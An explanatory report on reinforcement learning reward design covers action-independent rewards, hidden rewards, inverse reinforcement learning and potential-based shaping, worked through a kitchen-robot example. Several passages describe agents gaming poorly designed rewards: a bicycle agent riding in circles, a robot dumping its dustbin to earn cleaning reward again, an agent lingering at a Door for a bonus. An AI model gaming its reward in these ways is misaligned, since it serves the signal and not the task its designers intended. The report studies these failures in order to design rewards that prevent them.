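# Action-independent rewards in reinforcement learning and their relation to instrumental rewards

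## What a reward can depend on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Each action changes the world, and the program receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many rounds, the program shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Designers can largely choose what the reward measures. Someone who wants a clean kitchen could reward a robot for the condition of the floor, for making cleaning movements, or for a low reading on its dirt sensor. The choice affects what the robot learns to do and whether it can find out how well it is doing.

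### Agents, environments and returns

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the usual formal model in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner and decision maker is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. One step later, the agent gets a reward and the environment is in a new state. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. They also count the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot.

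A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

A cleaning robot in charge of one kitchen floor can be modeled as an MDP with two states and two actions. The floor is dirty or clean, and on each step the robot can vacuum or wait. A dirty floor becomes clean with probability 0.8 if the robot vacuums, and stays dirty if it waits. A clean floor stays clean if the robot vacuums, but becomes dirty with probability 0.1 if it waits. The robot earns a reward of 1 on each step that ends with a clean floor, and 0 otherwise.

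The agent tries to maximise its expected *discounted return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a floor that stays clean forever has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from a clean floor, the robot can achieve this value by vacuuming constantly, because the reward doesn't include a penalty for vacuuming. If the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each step of vacuuming, the value of this policy falls to 8, and the robot does better (about 8.7) by resting until crumbs appear.

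Real robots seldom see the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and many places look alike. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models this problem by adding to the MDP a set of *observations* and a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the resulting state. To act well in a POMDP, the agent needs memory. It combines its past actions and observations into a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and uses this to choose its actions.

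Suppose the kitchen robot's dirt sensor is right nine times out of ten. The robot starts on a floor it knows to be dirty and vacuums once, and the sensor reads "clean". The probability that the floor is clean is $0.8 \times 0.9$ divided by $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or about 97%. This calculation uses both the action and the observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the *history*; an *observation history* leaves out the actions.

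### Inputs of the reward

Each row below gives a possible input to the reward, with an example for the kitchen robot. The third column shows whether the reward in that example depends on the action itself.

| The reward depends on | Example | Does the action itself count? |
|---|---|---|
| State | 1 whenever the floor is clean | No |
| State and action | 1 whenever the floor is clean, less 0.2 if the robot is vacuuming | Yes |
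| State, action and next state | 1 when the floor goes from dirty to clean while the robot vacuums, and nothing if a resident mops it | Yes |
| Latest observation | 1 whenever the sensor reads "clean" | No |
| Observation history | 1 when the sensor has read "clean" three times running | No |
| Action-observation history | 1 when the sensor reads "clean" and the robot has vacuumed at most twice in the last ten steps | Yes |

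An *action-independent reward* depends on states or observations, and on the agent's actions only through their effects. An *action-dependent reward* can differ between two actions even when their effects are the same.

An action-independent reward can still depend on an action's effects, which common notation can obscure. Textbooks often write the reward as a function of state and action, $r(s,a)$, which is the average reward over the possible next states. In that form, the clean-floor reward gives 0.8 for vacuuming a dirty floor and 0 for waiting beside it. The whole difference comes from what vacuuming does to the floor, even though the notation makes it look like a reward for vacuuming itself. To tell whether a reward depends on the action itself, one has to hold the effects fixed and change only the action.

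Sutton and Barto give an example of a reward that depends on the action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state records only whether its battery is high or low. The robot can go from low to high by driving back to its base to recharge, for a reward of 0. It can also search for cans until the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue and recharge it, for a reward of −3. Both transitions start in the low state and end in the high state, so a reward that depends only on these states can't distinguish them. It could if the state also recorded rescues. Whether a reward is action-independent therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

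Rewards on states and rewards on observations are easy to confuse while the sensor works. If a tea towel covers the kitchen robot's sensor so that it always reads "clean", the observation reward is 1 on every step while the floor gets steadily dirtier. The state reward drops to 0 as soon as the floor is dirty, but the robot may not detect the drop.

The rows on histories are included because some tasks cannot be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which is a reward on a state, on a state and action, or on a state, action and next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this. Its simplest example is a world with two states and two actions, where the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Any Markov reward that makes both of the policies that do this optimal also makes either action optimal in either state, so it cannot rule out the policies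 that use the same action everywhere. The task "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is just the robot's position, has no Markov reward either. A reward on the action-observation history can express this task by rewarding each move that repeats the last one.

How much more do histories allow? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories, or between gambles over them. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory (von Neumann and Morgenstern's), then some function $u$ scores every history, and a reward follows at once: for a step $t$ after a history $h$, pay the change in score, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. The trouble is that computing this can take complete memory of everything that has happened. For a reward on the latest observation and action alone, Bowling and colleagues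 need a fifth axiom, which amounts to the equation

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Putting a step $t$ in front of a history must add a fixed reward $r(t)$ and multiply the value of the rest by a factor $\gamma(t)$. When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, an agent with even odds of two histories does not care which of them gets the extra step, even if it much prefers one history to the other. This is a substantive restriction on preferences, and a goal like "never do the same thing twice" violates it.

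A reward can also depend on a limited memory of past events. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the reward comes from a small automaton that reads the sequence of events and has a finite number of memory states. For the kitchen reward, the automaton only needs to count "clean" readings in a row, up to three.

### Whether the agent can find out its reward

Fixing the inputs of a reward settles what the number is. It does not settle whether the agent gets to see it.

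In the ordinary case, the agent has access to its reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards an outside observer supplies. Mathematically, the second kind reduces to the first, because a modeller can treat the reward as part of the observation. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) does this for any reward with finitely many values, and has no separate reward function.

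Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers the other cases. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. If the donation works, Alice usually does not see the result when it happens, and she may never see it. But the person exists, and somebody could check. Such a reward is *imperceptible*, meaning that it does not reach the agent as a signal when it occurs, though an experiment may reveal it.

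An agent usually has to give something up to find out what its reward is. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest version, in which the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty, called the query cost, and must judge when the information is worth it. Kosoy treats this as a special case, since an experiment can also take many steps or spoil the thing it measures. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a small example in which a button turns on a monitor that displays the reward, and the agent is penalized for as long as the monitor stays on. The best policy is to go straight to the goal without pushing the button, because the reward at the goal counts whether or not the agent sees it. But an agent that has never pushed the button can't learn that this policy is best.

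A reward can count even when the agent doesn't observe it, although people often describe reward as something the agent receives. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who rewards a robot and then leaves the room. The robot stops receiving rewards, but its task is unchanged, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

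A hidden reward is also different from a hidden state. In a POMDP, the agent may not know what state the world is in, whereas in a *monitored MDP*, the model Kazemipour and colleagues use, the agent sees the state but may not see the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) draws this contrast explicitly. An agent that knew the formula for its reward could calculate the missing rewards itself, though it might still have to learn how the environment and the monitor respond to its actions.

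An agent can know the formula for a reward and still be unable to learn anything about its value. Kosoy imagines that Alice cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of people in Africa, and that the world behaves exactly the same whatever the monster's condition and whether or not it exists. Such a reward is *unobservable*, meaning that no experiment can give any information about it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a formal version of this example, in which two hidden states carry different rewards but look the same to the agent. The agent must choose between two hypotheses about the world that recommend opposite actions. No amount of experience favours either hypothesis, so the agent cannot learn which action to take, even if no mistake is irreversible.

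How an agent should treat rewards it can never see is partly a matter of taste. Kazemipour and colleagues design their agent to assume the worst. In their example, an agent chooses among three paths. The right path leads to a snake, the middle one to gold bars, and the left one to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, it gives up on the left path and takes the gold. This is a sensible rule for a cautious agent, but it doesn't recover the missing information, and the agent misses out on the chest if it was there.

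The two distinctions are separate, but they constrain each other. An agent that knows the formula and keeps its records can always compute a reward defined on its observations or its own history. A reward defined on the state of the world can be perceived, imperceptible or unobservable, depending on what traces the state leaves.

### Two meanings of "instrumental reward"

In everyday use, an instrumental reward is one given for something useful only because it leads to something else. Sutton and Barto warn against such rewards in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Designers sometimes add them on purpose to help an agent learn faster, and Abel and colleagues call these "bread crumbs". This report uses the term *reward for a means* for all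 of these rewards.

Kosoy's *instrumental reward function* is a reward that depends only on how the environment would respond, from now on, to anything the agent might try. This definition does not involve means and ends. Below, the phrase always has Kosoy's meaning.

A reward can be instrumental in either sense without being instrumental in the other. If the residents want a clean floor for its own sake, a reward for a clean floor is not a reward for a means. It can still be an instrumental reward function, because a clean floor and a dirty one lead to different sensor readings from then on. Now suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for having vacuumed at some point this morning, because vacuuming tends to lead to clean floors. This is a reward for a means. But it is not an instrumental reward function if the floor is in the same condition either way and no log or flat battery shows that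 the robot vacuumed, because the world will then respond identically whether or not it did.

The morning reward also depends on an action, so we need to ask what a designer loses by leaving actions out of the reward, and whether a fuller description of the state can make up for the loss. Leaving actions out does not by itself make a reward function instrumental, since the monster's condition involves no action of Alice's. We therefore also need to establish when an action-independent reward depends only on how the world will respond.

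## Turning action-dependent rewards into state rewards

A designer can sometimes leave actions out of a reward without losing anything. In other cases, no reward on the existing states can produce the behaviour the designer wants, so the designer has to add information to the state. Which case applies depends on how the actions affect the world.

### Averaging over next states

Take a Markov reward in its most general form, $R(s,a,s')$. If $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the designer can replace this reward with its average:

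$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Every policy keeps the same expected return, because the expected return is a discounted sum of expected rewards, and the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$ in both versions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that rewards that depend on the next state therefore add no generality as long as the MDP stays fixed.

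For example, suppose the reward is 1 when the kitchen floor goes from dirty to clean while the robot vacuums, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over outcomes, it is 0.8 for vacuuming a dirty floor and 0 for everything else. The averaged reward gives 0.8 even when the floor stays dirty, but the expected reward is the same. Many different rewards share this average, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that swapping one for another never changes the expected return of any action under any policy. An agent that cared about the spread of its returns could still distinguish them, but most of reinforcement learning uses only the mean, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) observes.

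The average is correct for only one set of transition probabilities. If the robot's filter clogs and vacuuming works half the time, the correct average falls to 0.5, and a designer who wrote down 0.8 now gives too much reward for vacuuming. The original reward stays correct because it depends on the next state. Designers also rarely know the transition probabilities in advance, so a reward on the next state can be easier to specify, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

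### Actions with the same effects

Averaging gets rid of the next state but leaves the action in place. To see when the action can go too, consider the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose that actions $a$ and $b$ have the same transition probabilities in $s$. The second term is then the same for both. If the reward depends only on states, possibly including the next state, the first term is also the same, because both actions lead to each next state with the same probability. This gives an *equal-effects test*: if a designer wants the agent to prefer one of two actions with identical transition probabilities, no reward on the existing states can produce that preference.

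Suppose the kitchen robot has a light brush and a heavy brush that both clean as well as its old one. The heavy brush takes more effort, so the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each step it is used. Starting from a clean floor with $\gamma = 0.9$, constant vacuuming is worth 10 with the light brush and 8 with the heavy one. If the designer removes the effort penalty and rewards only a clean floor, both are worth 10. Increasing the reward for a clean floor raises both values equally, so the robot still has no reason to choose the light brush.

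Even when actions have different effects, a state reward may not be able to replace an action-dependent one. The original robot, which could only vacuum or wait, did best under the effort penalty by vacuuming when the floor was dirty and waiting when it was clean. Compared with waiting, vacuuming raises the chance that the floor will be clean next by 0.8 if it is dirty now and by 0.1 if it is clean now. If the reward depends on only one state at a time, the best action depends only on whether reaching a clean floor is worth more than reaching a dirty one. If it is worth more, the robot should vacuum in both states. If it is worth less, the robot should wait in both, and if the two are worth the same, every policy is equally good. So no such reward makes vacuuming only when the floor is dirty the single best policy.

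A reward that depends on two successive states can produce this policy, but it also gives the robot a reason to make the floor dirty. If the designer gives a reward of 1 each time the floor goes from dirty to clean, the robot rests on a clean floor because it can't get more reward until the floor is dirty again. If it could empty its dustbin onto the floor, it would do so to get the reward for cleaning it again.

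### Recording the action in the state

The designer can always get around these limits by enlarging the state. Let the new state be $X_t = (S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, S_t)$, which records the previous state and action as well as the current state, with a blank record at the start. Pay nothing in the starting state, and afterwards pay $\rho(X_t) = r(S_{t-1},A_{t-1})/\gamma$. This is a reward on the new state alone, and it pays for each action one step late. Dividing by $\gamma$ cancels the extra discounting:

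$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \rho(X_t) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(S_{t-1},A_{t-1})$$

$$= \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(S_t,A_t).$$

The two returns are equal on every run, so they are equal in expectation for every policy. The record does not affect later transitions or the rewards for later actions, so the agent gains nothing by using it, and the optimal policies of the original problem remain optimal. The proof requires $\gamma > 0$, because an agent with $\gamma = 0$ ignores any reward delayed by a step.

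The table below applies this to the kitchen robot with its effort cost of 0.2 for vacuuming.

| Recorded state and action | Original reward $r(s,a)$ | Reward one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty, vacuum | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| Dirty, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, vacuum | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| Clean, wait | 0.9 | 1 |

Multiplying the last column by 0.9 gives back the middle one. The formula divides by 0.9 because it gives the reward for the state in which a step begins. If the reward for a state arrives at the end of the step that leads to it, as in the earlier kitchen examples, the designer can skip the division.

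This conversion enlarges the state space from $n$ states to up to $n^2k + n$, where $k$ is the number of actions. That is 10 states for the kitchen, but about 10 million for a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions. A designer can often keep the state space smaller by recording less. If the only action-dependent part of the reward is a fixed penalty for effort, one extra bit recording whether the robot just vacuumed is enough, which only doubles the number of states.

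Another construction needs fewer states but more time steps. The aimacode website, which accompanies the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, includes an exercise on converting $R(s,a,s')$ to $r(s,a)$, and then $r(s,a)$ to a state reward. *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) solves the first part by inserting an in-between state after each action. The agent collects the reward there, divided by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and then moves on automatically. The new discount rate is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so two new steps discount as much as one old step. For a reward $r(s,a)$, one in-between state per state-action pair is enough, for a total of $n + nk$ states. The problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions then needs 11,000 states, but every run takes twice as many steps.

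Both constructions are consistent with the equal-effects test. In the enlarged problem, the light and heavy brushes no longer have the same effects, because they leave different records. The designer has made the action an effect by definition. This definition doesn't establish whether anything in the kitchen keeps such a record, which matters for instrumental reward functions.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

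These conversions start from an existing reward, so they can't help with a task that has none. The first section mentioned such a task, in which an agent in a world with two states and two actions must use each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can express this task, whatever the transition probabilities and discount rate, because an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal action the agent picks in the other.

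Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial ranking of policies, or as a partial ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes tasks with no Markov reward. For sets of acceptable policies, the result depends on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that always takes the second action. No Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. But if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as they all beat the fourth, a lower reward for the second action in both states is enough.

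To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state, and solves a set of linear constraints on the rewards. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share of tasks with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to hand-picked examples, but the worlds were tiny and random, so the percentages are weak evidence about tasks people care about.

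If the algorithm fails, the state may leave out something the task needs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithm to detect this. Bowling and colleagues stress that these results require the reward to be Markov in the same state space as the environment. On the grid where the task is "always move in the same direction", adding the last move to the state lets a Markov reward express the task.

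Abel and colleagues prove that a single state-only reward cannot always express the same task in two environments. This is their closest result to a comparison between state-only rewards and rewards that include actions, since none of their theorems compares the two directly. In the proof, the agent starts in a state that sends it to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and its task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, the effects are reversed. The task therefore amounts to reaching state 1 and staying there in the first environment, and reaching state 2 and staying there in the second. A state reward can express either version, but no single state reward can express both.

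Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that include actions, but their own example isn't one, because a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 or action 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise, works in both environments. The kitchen example compares the two kinds of reward within a single environment. The effort cost makes "vacuum when dirty, rest when clean" the only best policy, which no reward based only on the floor's current condition can do.

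Across the pair of environments, the agent keeps the same actions under an action reward but the same target states under a state reward. A designer who wants the same outcome in a changed environment would choose the state reward. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour usually want that too.

### Inferring a state reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. If that reward is correct, it can also predict what the agent would do in a new environment. Finding the correct reward is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

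Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity exactly for an *entropy-regularised* agent, which earns a bonus for varying its actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. An observer of such an agent learns how strongly it prefers one action to another, as well as which action it prefers. Even so, for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability and any function $v$ on states, the reward

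$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly that policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers and the policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of them, leaving $n$ free. The observer can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, assuming a state-only reward cuts the number of unknowns from $nk$ to $n$. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) justifies this assumption by showing that an action-dependent reward can fail when the environment changes. In its example, an agent starts in state S, goes to A or B, and returns to S. The true reward is +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B, but a learner could instead infer +1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads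 to B. The two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score assigned to each state and doesn't change the best policy. But if the two actions' destinations are then swapped, an agent maximizing the inferred reward goes to B repeatedly.

Fu and colleagues give a condition under which a state-only learner avoids this mistake. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is *decomposable* if all its states are linked. They prove that if the true reward is state-only, the environment is decomposable, and the learner finds a state-only reward with the same optimal policy in that environment, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. It therefore gives the right behaviour under any dynamics. They also prove a converse: if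 the true reward is state-only, any reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must be state-only too. The converse needs that assumption because a true reward that includes a penalty for effort gives the right behaviour under all dynamics without being state-only.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues support the state-only assumption when the environment changes. In random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward depended only on the state, a state-only learner recovered it. After the transition probabilities were changed, the state-only reward still led to optimal performance, whereas a learned state-action reward did little better than random behaviour. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. Training on the learned state-only reward gave an average score of 130 over five runs, compared with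 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing a policy that had imitated the healthy ant. When the environment stayed the same, the state-only restriction could lower performance. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

*oIRL* (2020) builds on this method and again learns state-only rewards to separate the goal from the dynamics. But Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in the decomposability theorem. With only one action, for example, every state can be linked to every other, yet watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward.

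Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward from behaviour. Assume that $0 < \gamma < 1$, that the observer knows the policy, $\lambda$ and the transition probabilities, and that some state-only reward fits the behaviour. The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of state whose expected next value, from every state, does not depend on the action. This condition reduces to linked states if transitions are deterministic, or if every state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

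The kitchen meets the exact condition because vacuuming and waiting lead to a clean floor with different probabilities. The condition fails if the robot alternates between the kitchen and its charging dock regardless of its actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward in every kitchen state and subtracting 1 in every dock state then changes no decision, because the 0.9 added in the kitchen cancels with the discounted 1 subtracted in the dock one step later.

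Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms and extends these results. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition in terms of shaping. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if adding a constant is the only shaping that keeps a state-only reward state-only. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the general ambiguity result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour provides no information about rewards in situations the expert has no chance of reaching. The state-only assumption leaves more ambiguity about the reward when the agent always takes the best action. In this setting, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs an environment in which one policy fits a larger share of the possible state-only rewards than another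 does. A learner that initially treats all such rewards as equally likely therefore favours some policies before seeing any behaviour.

All of this assumes that a state-only reward fits the behaviour in the first place, which an observer can check. Cao and colleagues prove that one exists if and only if some function $v$ satisfies

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,b)\big]\,v(s')$$

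for every state $s$ and every pair of actions $a$ and $b$. If the two actions have the same effects, the right-hand side is 0, so the agent must use them equally often. The robot with two brushes breaks this rule. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an effort cost of 0.2, it picks the light brush 73% of the times it vacuums, which no state-only reward can explain. For the robot that can only vacuum or wait, the equation requires the log-odds of vacuuming to be eight times as large on a dirty floor as on a clean one. The effort cost breaks that ratio as well.

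An observer who rejects the state-only assumption can use more varied behaviour instead. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover a reward on states and actions, up to a constant, by watching two agents that share the reward but have different discount rates or sufficiently different environments. The kitchen satisfies their condition for any two different positive discount rates. Watching one robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ and another with $\gamma = 0.5$ would therefore be enough to recover the four original rewards in the table, up to a common constant.

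## Rewards for means and rewards for ends

A designer may reward a state because they want it for itself, or only because they expect it to lead to something else, and the reward does not show which. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health but would rather have ice cream, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

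The difference matters most when an agent can collect the reward for the means over and over without going on to the end.

### A bonus for standing at the Door

Suppose an agent is at a Door that leads to a Goal. On each step it can wait or go through. Reaching the Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount rate is 0.9. Going through now is worth 10, going through after one wait is worth 9, and waiting forever is worth 0.

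The designer adds a bonus of 2 for every step that ends at the Door, to help the agent find it. Waiting there forever is now worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, twice as much as going through. Waiting $k$ steps and then going through is worth $20 - 10 \times 0.9^k$, which rises with $k$, so the agent always does better by putting off the Goal for one more step. Any bonus above 1 has the same effect.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. According to their account, which Klassen quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

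Giving the bonus only once removes the reason to wait, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still lead the agent to choose a worse route. Suppose the agent starts in a hall and can reach the Goal in one step through a side entrance or in two steps through the Door. Without the bonus, the side entrance is worth 10 and the Door route 9. A single bonus of 2 for reaching the Door raises the Door route's value to 11, so the agent takes the longer route.

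### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which typically estimates how promising the state is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the Door has a potential of 2 and the Goal a potential of 0. Going through now gives a reward of $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 2 = 8$. Each wait gives $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$, so waiting forever has a return of $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$. The difference between going and waiting is 10, the same as before the designer added the potentials.

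The agent still gets a reward on the way. If the hall has a potential of 0, the agent gets 1.8 for reaching the Door from there. It loses this reward when it leaves the Door, because the $-2$ it receives one step later is $-1.8$ when discounted to its value in the hall. The Door route is worth $1.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 9$ and the side entrance is worth 10, so the shorter route is still better.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

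$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle of the path appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms are multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. This is called *telescoping*. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

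Adding a bonus of this form to any MDP therefore leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged, which is Ng and colleagues' theorem. Klassen adds that the bonus shifts the value of every policy from state $s$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

This form of bonus also removes the kitchen robot's reason to empty its dustbin onto a clean floor. If a clean floor has a potential of 1, a dirty one has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, emptying the dustbin gives a bonus of −1. Cleaning up on the next step gives 0.9, or 0.81 after discounting, for a total of −0.19. Leaving the floor clean for both steps gives −0.1 and then a discounted −0.09, which is the same total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can still give a positive bonus, but no policy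 can raise its total by looping.

When episodes can end, the theorem requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. Suppose the Door also opens onto a Garden, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 5. If the designer gives the Garden a potential of 10, the shaped reward for entering it is $5 + 9 - 2 = 12$, and the agent prefers it to the Goal. Because the episode ends there, no later step offsets the 9. With a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 3 for the Garden and 8 for the Goal, which restores the original gap of 5.

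Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, potential differences are the only bonuses on transitions that are safe in every environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely use some other bonuses. For example, a bonus of 0.5 per step at the Door is not a potential difference, but it does no harm if the Goal is worth 10, because waiting forever is worth only 5. It would do harm if the Goal were worth 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends the 1999 result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

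### What a good potential does for learning

Any potential preserves the optimal policies, but a good one can make them much easier to learn. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. At the Door this value is 10. With that potential, going through gives a reward of $10 - 10 = 0$ and waiting gives $9 - 10 = -1$, so the next reward is enough to identify the better action. Designers don't know the optimal values in advance, but they can estimate them. In a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used $-(\text{number of moves to the goal})/0.8$ as the potential. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

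A potential can also mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a grid with a goal and some lava, where entering either ends the episode. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because ending the episode raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the lava and the goal bring the same discounted total of bonuses, so only the task reward affects which is better. But an agent that has not yet learned what lies ahead may prefer the lava.

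The designer can change these immediate rewards without changing the best policy. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the bonus for stepping into the lava from 0.5 to −0.5 and barely affects ordinary steps. The reward for stepping into the goal also falls by 1, so the task reward has to be large enough to make that step attractive to an agent that has just started learning.

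### Bonuses whose total depends on actions

Some bonuses that researchers want to use cannot be written as potential differences. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies exploration bonuses, using Montezuma's Revenge as a test case. Points in this Atari game are so rare that an agent may never learn to score without a bonus. Researchers often add *random network distillation* (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent can lower its score by pursuing this bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, it tends to seek out danger, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

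Earlier methods made such bonuses safe by subtracting them later. *Potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM) subtracts them all at the end of the episode, and *generalized reward matching* (GRM) can subtract each one after a fixed delay. In both cases, the expected total of the bonus from any moment on doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Both methods rely on this independence, because adding the same amount to every action's expected return doesn't change which action is best.

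This requirement is different from requiring the reward to be action-independent. The bonus of 2 per step at the Door is action-independent, but the total bonus depends on the agent's actions. It is 0 if the agent goes now and 20 if it waits forever.

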